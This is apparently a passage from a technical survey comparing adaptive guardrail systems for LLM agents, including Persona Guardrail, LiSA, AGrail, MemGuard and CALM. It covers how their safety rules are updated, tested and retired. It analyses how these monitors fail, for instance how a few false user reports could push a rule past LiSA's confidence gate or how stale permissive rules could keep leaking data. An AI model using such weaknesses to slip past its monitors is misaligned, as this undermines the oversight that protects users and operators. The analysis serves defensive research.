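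A change of tools can make AgentSpec rules nearly useless. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested handwritten rules on agents with four sets of tools. Rules for an agent that used Slack stopped every attack in which the agent attempted a forbidden action, but rules written for one set of tools caught almost nothing when applied to another. AutoSpec might adapt such rules after enough labelled failures, but nobody has measured how many it would need or how much harm would occur in the meantime.

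### Sealed tests and Persona Guardrail

One way to detect overfitting is to keep some examples hidden until the editing is finished. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, did this with a plain-language policy that stops programmers from sending passwords and confidential data to coding agents. They made 2,000 prompts from templates and kept prompts from related templates in the same group, so that no hidden prompt was a reworded version of a visible one. They edited the policy on visible prompts, froze it, and ran the final test once, on 927 hidden prompts. The policy caught 96.5% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the others.

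But a sealed test works properly only once, because if the maintainers read its errors and edit the policy again, its prompts become tuning examples. A guardrail that changes every week needs a steady supply of new hidden examples and a procedure for keeping them hidden.

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe such a procedure at the ride-hailing company Uber. Each of the company's agents has plain-language lists of what it may and may not do, and a language model checks requests and answers against them. A change to a list goes through these steps:

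1. The team divides the examples into a discovery pool and held-out pools before anyone proposes a change. Near-duplicates and variants of one attack stay together.
2. A program groups the errors in the discovery pool and suggests changes to a copy of the list. It can't alter the labels, approve its own suggestions or edit the list in use.
3. The team tests the draft on three held-out pools: clear cases that it must not get wrong, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of real traffic. The draft has to meet preset limits in all three.
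4. A person reviews it.
5. The draft runs in shadow mode, where it judges real requests but blocks nothing, and staff examine its disagreements with the current list.
6. It takes effect for a limited share of traffic, and the old list returns if anything gets worse.

No change takes effect automatically. AutoSpec, by contrast, uses the same labelled sessions to propose, select and accept edits. The stored cases used for GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules resemble the pool of clear cases, but their maintainers had no separate set of unseen cases for testing whether a correction also worked on new patients.

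Pal and colleagues tested successive versions of an allowlist, a list of permitted requests and answers, on separate thirds of a benchmark, so that each version faced cases that had not influenced it:

| Version | Accuracy | Forbidden cases allowed | Legitimate cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Second | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Third | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The first revision clearly helped. It is less certain that the second did, because each third has only about 670 cases and a gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The rise in blocked legitimate cases could also be chance, but it is the change most worth tracking over further revisions. The benchmark is probably easier than live traffic, because its labels come from the same list of permitted behaviour that the guardrail enforces and more than a quarter of its messages come from fill-in templates.

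In the same study, Pal and colleagues added a blocklist of forbidden requests and answers to the improved allowlist. The share of forbidden cases that got through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate cases blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%, and overall accuracy fell by a point. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do, since wrongly allowing a bank transfer does more harm than wrongly refusing a question about opening hours. Pal and colleagues also advise removing overlaps between the two lists, because conflicting entries make the model's verdict less certain.

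Pal and colleagues report that, in production, Persona Guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of forbidden ones. They don't report how these rates or the length of the lists have changed over time. The held-out pools can also become less reliable as tests, because the team learns something about them from each rejected draft, although new samples of real traffic slow this down.

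The procedure also does little to keep the lists short. New features, new attacks, changes in use and confirmed errors can all prompt a revision, but an entry that no longer has any effect causes no errors, so nobody has a reason to review it. The same steps could test deletions if the program removed one entry from a draft and ran the draft in shadow mode to see which real requests received a different verdict. This test would not show whether an entry that guards against a rare disaster is safe to delete.

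## LiSA: rebuilding the rules from all reports

LiSA, which Kim and colleagues developed at Google and Seoul National University, updates its rules automatically from users' reports, whereas Persona Guardrail relies on people to approve each change. Some of the reports may be wrong, so LiSA counts the evidence for and against each general rule and uses the rule only when the evidence is strong enough. It doesn't try to identify which reports are wrong.

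### Broad rules and local rules

LiSA supplies rules to a guard model whose weights never change. During the day, the model allows or refuses requests, and users report its mistakes along with the correct verdict. LiSA then updates the rules overnight.

A larger language model reads all the day's reports at once and writes up to three broad rules, each with a verdict of "appropriate" or "inappropriate". One of these is the rule quoted earlier about professionals sharing general or public information.

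A broad rule can fail when small differences between cases change the right verdict. To find where this happens, LiSA groups similar cases from all past reports. If a group contains both verdicts, a program fills in a template to produce at least one local rule for each verdict in that group. In one example, people pass on the news that a friend attended a public lecture. This was appropriate in cases about ordinary lectures and interfaith dialogue, but inappropriate in cases about fringe groups with radical beliefs. The local rules list these differences.

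For each new request, LiSA retrieves at most five similar past cases, two broad rules and two local rules. The guard model decides whether each rule applies and whether a local rule should override a broad one. Conflicting rules can therefore appear in the same prompt, and the model has to reconcile them without a fixed priority order. If LiSA finds no usable rule, the model decides as it would without LiSA.

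### Merging old rules instead of adding new ones

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for agents that browse the web or fix software. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes down general lessons. The system adds these lessons to the memory without comparing them with the old ones, so the memory only grows. The researchers kept this step simple to show what the lessons themselves contributed.

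Suppose the file agent's guardrail learned this way. On Monday, users complain that the agent won't delete temporary files, so the guardrail adds a rule allowing that. On Tuesday, similar complaints about cache files lead to a second rule that nearly duplicates the first. On Wednesday, the agent deletes a temporary file that a word processor has open, and the guardrail adds a rule against deleting temporary files, which conflicts with Monday's rule.

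Kim and colleagues object to this kind of growth because a new report can also show that two old rules say the same thing, or that one of them is too broad. LiSA would probably merge Monday's and Tuesday's rules and add up their evidence. It would also detect that the cases about temporary files have different verdicts, and create local rules that distinguish open files from closed ones. The result resembles a ripple-down exception, but a program derives it from all the stored cases, whereas a ripple-down exception comes from an expert comparing two cases.

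LiSA rebuilds its local rules completely but its broad rules less thoroughly. It keeps every broad rule the language model has written, groups them by similarity each night, and uses the most typical rule from each group word for word. The model processes only the new reports, using about 2,700 tokens per report regardless of the memory's size. The drawback is that the wording of earlier broad rules is never revised in light of later reports.

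A badly written rule can therefore last a long time. When Kim and colleagues had the small guard model write the rules instead of the larger one, the final score fell from 0.962 to 0.915.

Merging rules by similarity could combine rules with opposite verdicts. "Allow deletion of temporary files" and "refuse deletion of temporary files" differ by one word, so a measure of textual similarity may rate them as similar. Kim and colleagues don't describe a check that two rules have the same verdict before LiSA merges them. If LiSA merged these two, evidence for one would count in favour of the other.

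### How much evidence a rule needs

LiSA stores two numbers with each broad rule: *s*, the reports that support its verdict, and *c*, the reports that contradict it. From these it calculates a confidence score:

*confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)*

The Beta distribution describes how often the rule is likely to be right on future cases, given the reports so far and assuming every rate was equally plausible at the start. The δ-quantile is a cautious estimate of this rate, because the probability that the true rate is lower is only δ. Kim and colleagues set δ to 5% and give the guard model a broad rule only if the rule's confidence is at least 0.55.

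For a rule with no contradictions, the formula simplifies to

*confidence = δ^(1/(s + 1))*

A rule with only one supporting report gets a confidence of 0.22, even if it has been right every time so far. Four supporting reports give 0.549, just below the threshold, and five give 0.61. Local rules are exempt from this threshold because, by design, they come from places where the evidence is mixed.

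The gate's formal guarantee is weak. Kim and colleagues prove that a rule that passes has an expected error rate of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. A rule with five supports and no contradictions has a lower expected error rate, one in seven, if the counts are a fair sample of its performance.

They may not be, because a new rule's counts come from all of that day's reports, including those about other subjects. If users report five needless refusals in a day, each new "appropriate" rule starts with five supports and passes the gate at once, even if only one report concerned its subject. Merging rules adds their counts, so merging two similar rules from the same day would count the same reports twice.

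The rule about public information ended with 170 supports and 2 contradictions. The longest simulated deployment had only 500 cases, so if each of these 172 counts came from a separate mistake, the guardrail got more than a third of the cases wrong. LiSA probably counted some reports more than once, or counted correct verdicts as well as reported mistakes.

If LiSA counts only reported mistakes, it can reject a rule that is usually right. Suppose a rule with ten supports is right in 57 of the next 60 cases (95%). Users report the three failures but not the 57 successes, and three contradictions are enough to take the rule below the threshold.

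### How slowly a stale rule retires

The same formula determines how long a rule survives after it has become wrong. These figures follow from Kim and colleagues' settings:

| Supporting reports | Confidence before any contradiction | Contradictions needed to fall below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 28 |
| 170 | 0.98 | about 114 |

LiSA is slow to retire a well-supported rule because its formula gives last year's reports the same weight as today's. Suppose a company decides that its project names, which used to be public, are now confidential. A rule that allows sharing them and has 50 supports would stay in use until LiSA had recorded 28 contradictions. If users noticed and reported one leak in ten, the agent would have leaked names about 280 times by then.

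LiSA might correct the verdicts sooner than that. After the first report of a leak, a group of similar cases could contain both verdicts, and the guard model would then see local rules alongside the old broad one. But those rules would be written to distinguish the old cases from the new ones, when the only relevant difference is that the policy has changed.

One remedy is to count only the latest 20 reports for each rule. Six contradictions in a row would then be enough to retire any rule, however much support it once had. But if 20% of reports were wrong, a good rule would have at least six contradictions among its latest 20 reports about a fifth of the time.

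Another remedy is to raise the threshold. At 0.9, two contradictions would retire a rule with 50 supports. But a new rule would need 28 supports before anyone could use it, and if 20% of reports were wrong, even a correct rule would eventually fall below the threshold. The old evidence that keeps a stale rule in use also protects a good rule from false reports, so developers have to decide whether they expect stale rules or false reports more often.

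LiSA can use different thresholds for the two verdicts, so a bank could require more evidence to permit something than to refuse it. Kim and colleagues didn't test this properly, because most surviving rules soon had such high confidence that changing the threshold made little difference.

### Results with correct and incorrect reports

Kim and colleagues simulated deployments with three collections of test cases. Two concern privacy, and the guardrail judged 50 cases a day from each for ten days. The third, AgentHarm, concerns harmful tasks for agents, and the guardrail judged 60 of its cases a day for five days. After each day, the researchers gave the guardrail the right verdict for every case it had misjudged, then tested it on separate cases.

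They compared LiSA with three other methods. Synapse retrieves similar past cases without writing rules. AGrail keeps checklists. The version of ReasoningBank in this test turned reported mistakes into general rules, without LiSA's local rules or gate. To simulate unreliable users, the researchers reversed some of the reported verdicts at random. The table gives the final scores with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard model. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for refusals and for permissions:

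| Reports reversed | LiSA | ReasoningBank | Synapse | AGrail | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.891 | 0.857 | 0.818 |
| 10% | 0.933 | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.818 |
| 20% | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.818 |

General rules helped most when the reports were correct, but a general rule based on one reversed report can spread that mistake to many later cases. With 20% of reports reversed, ReasoningBank lost two-thirds of its improvement over the unadapted guardrail, while LiSA lost less than a third.

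Ouyang and colleagues had found their original system much less sensitive to errors. A web-shopping agent's success rate hardly changed as the accuracy of the model judging its attempts varied between 70% and 90%. A lesson from a misjudged shopping attempt may still contain sensible advice, whereas a reversed safety report gives exactly the wrong verdict. Error tolerance in ordinary agent memory is therefore poor evidence that a guardrail will tolerate errors.

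In ablations with correct reports, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959. The gate mattered much more when 20% of reports were reversed, and LiSA scored 0.854 without it. A simpler gate, based on the share of reports that supported a rule, scored 0.883 because it treated a rule with one supporting report the same as a rule with fifty.

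The local rules have no such protection. Suppose five similar reports should all have the same verdict, but each verdict has a 20% chance of being reversed. The group then has a 67% chance of containing both verdicts, in which case LiSA will create local rules for a distinction that doesn't exist. This may be one reason LiSA without the gate did no better than ReasoningBank on unreliable reports.

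The experiments don't show that merging the broad rules helped. A version of LiSA without the local rules and gate still merged broad rules, but it scored 0.925 on correct reports, slightly below ReasoningBank's 0.936. The difference is well within the variation between runs. Merging may matter only in a larger set. LiSA writes at most three broad rules a day, so it had no more than 30 after ten days, but it could write more than a thousand in a year.

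### AGrail's checklists

Unlike LiSA, AGrail deletes rules. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, store a list of safety checks for each type of action an agent takes. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail does the following:

1. It retrieves the checks for the most similar past action.
2. One language model, the Analyzer, rewrites the list. It can revise checks, merge repeated ones and add new ones.
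3. A second copy of the model, the Executor, goes through the list. It deletes any check that is redundant, wrong or an obstacle to legitimate work, and carries out the others by reasoning or with a tool.
4. The guardrail allows or blocks the action and stores the revised list.

For example, if an agent wants to move a file, a check might use a tool to find out whether the move would overwrite another file with the same name.

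Luo and colleagues tested the clean-up by filling the memory with irrelevant and redundant checks. The list settled close to the correct one after about four rounds, but each test repeated the same action. AGrail also relies on its own model to judge whether a check blocks legitimate work. If the model misclassifies a harmless action as harmful, nothing prompts it to delete the check responsible.

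The order of cases had a large effect when the model was weak. Across three random orders, accuracy averaged 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard deviation 1.2 points) and 72.8% with the smaller GPT-4o mini (standard deviation 8.3 points). This supports Kim and colleagues' concern that rules edited one case at a time depend on the order of the cases. It also suggests that AGrail might have scored higher in their test with a stronger guard model.

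Kim and colleagues attribute AGrail's low score to checklists that are too coarse to distinguish similar cases with different verdicts. "Check whether the information is confidential" is sensible advice for every case about Ben's lecture, but it doesn't determine the verdict in any of them.

### Conditions the simulation left out

The right verdicts never changed during the simulation, so LiSA never had to retire a rule that had once been correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that norms may change in a real deployment and that reports may arrive late or contain systematic errors.

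The gate catches systematic errors less reliably than random ones. If five users report the same justified refusal because they dislike it, their reports agree, and five agreeing reports are enough to pass. An attacker could also file five false reports. To prevent this, LiSA would need data on who sent each report and how far to trust them.

The simulated users also reported every mistake. Real users notice a refusal because it stops their work, but they may never find out that an agent has leaked something. Most reports would then be about unnecessary refusals, and the rule set could gradually become more permissive. Hu and Hooi's defence has the opposite bias, because it learns only from harmful answers.

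LiSA also depends on similarity search at run time, when it retrieves the two closest broad rules and then applies the gate to them. If both fail, the guard model receives no broad rule, even if the third closest would have passed. LiSA never deletes rules with low confidence, so as they accumulate, the search could increasingly retrieve them instead of good ones. Applying the gate before the search would avoid this.

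### MemGuard: a limit on active records

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed limit on memory size with agents that use a command line, fix software or browse websites. Most of the records in memory describe how to do a task, but a quarter to a third are warnings drawn from failures, such as a reminder to check that a table row is the right one before editing it.

A language model scores each finished task, and any lesson from that task keeps the score. MemGuard activates a lesson only if the score and the model's confidence are high enough. After every task, it merges duplicates and resolves conflicts in favour of the record with the better score. It keeps at most 384 active records, or 512 for web agents, and summarises or archives the excess.

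When Wang and colleagues switched off upkeep (merging, conflict resolution and archiving), one model's success rates fell by 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points on four benchmarks. They also ran a much longer test than LiSA's, with 2,294 software problems in order of date. MemGuard and ReasoningBank solved equal shares of the first fifth, but MemGuard was 5.9 points ahead in the last fifth. This is consistent with a memory without upkeep getting worse as it grows. But MemGuard also selects its lessons more carefully, so upkeep may not explain the whole gap.

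The evidence for the limit itself is weaker. On a benchmark of web tasks, success rose from 54.6% with a limit of 128 records to 58.4% with 512, then fell to 57.7% with 1,024. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to marginal and conflicting records. But with the limit of 512, the agent finished with 418 active records, so it may never have reached the limit. If so, raising the limit would have had no effect, and the small drop would be due to chance.

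A limit could remove the wrong safety rules. MemGuard archives weak or outdated records first and gives priority to records that an agent has often reused successfully. The backup rule described earlier would look unnecessary by that standard. Exempting rules against severe harm from the limit would be safer.

### CALM: replacing contradicted entries

LiSA may need dozens of contradictions to retire a rule, but CALM can replace an entry after just one. Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) developed CALM for assistants that remember facts from long conversations. If a user moves from Seattle to Boston, the assistant should use the new city but still be able to say where the user lived before.

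CALM compares new entries with old ones and gives each conflict a fixed strength based on its type, such as 0.94 for a change of location. If the strength is at least 0.75 and the evidence isn't merely suggestive, the new entry supersedes the old one. CALM keeps the old entry with a link to its replacement and uses it only for questions about the past. It can also mark an entry as stale if it depended strongly on one that has been superseded.

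This selection also withholds useful memories. In a test, CALM's filter blocked 81% of the erroneous memories and 28% of the useful ones. A guardrail that withheld useful safety rules at that rate would miss many harmful actions.

Immediate replacement suits personal facts, such as a home address, because users know them. A complaint about a refusal has less authority, and one false complaint shouldn't switch off a safety rule. A guardrail could replace an old rule at once when an authorised manager changes the policy, but put users' reports through a gate like LiSA's. In the example of the project names, it would then retire the old rule on the day of the decision, before any leak. It could keep the old rule as a record of what was allowed at the time, which would help anyone investigating an old incident.

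CALM doesn't mark an entry as stale because of its age alone, and LiSA's formula doesn't include age. That protects rules that guard against rare disasters, which may be old and still correct. It also means that a rule that causes needless refusals can remain in force for years if users work around it instead of reporting it.
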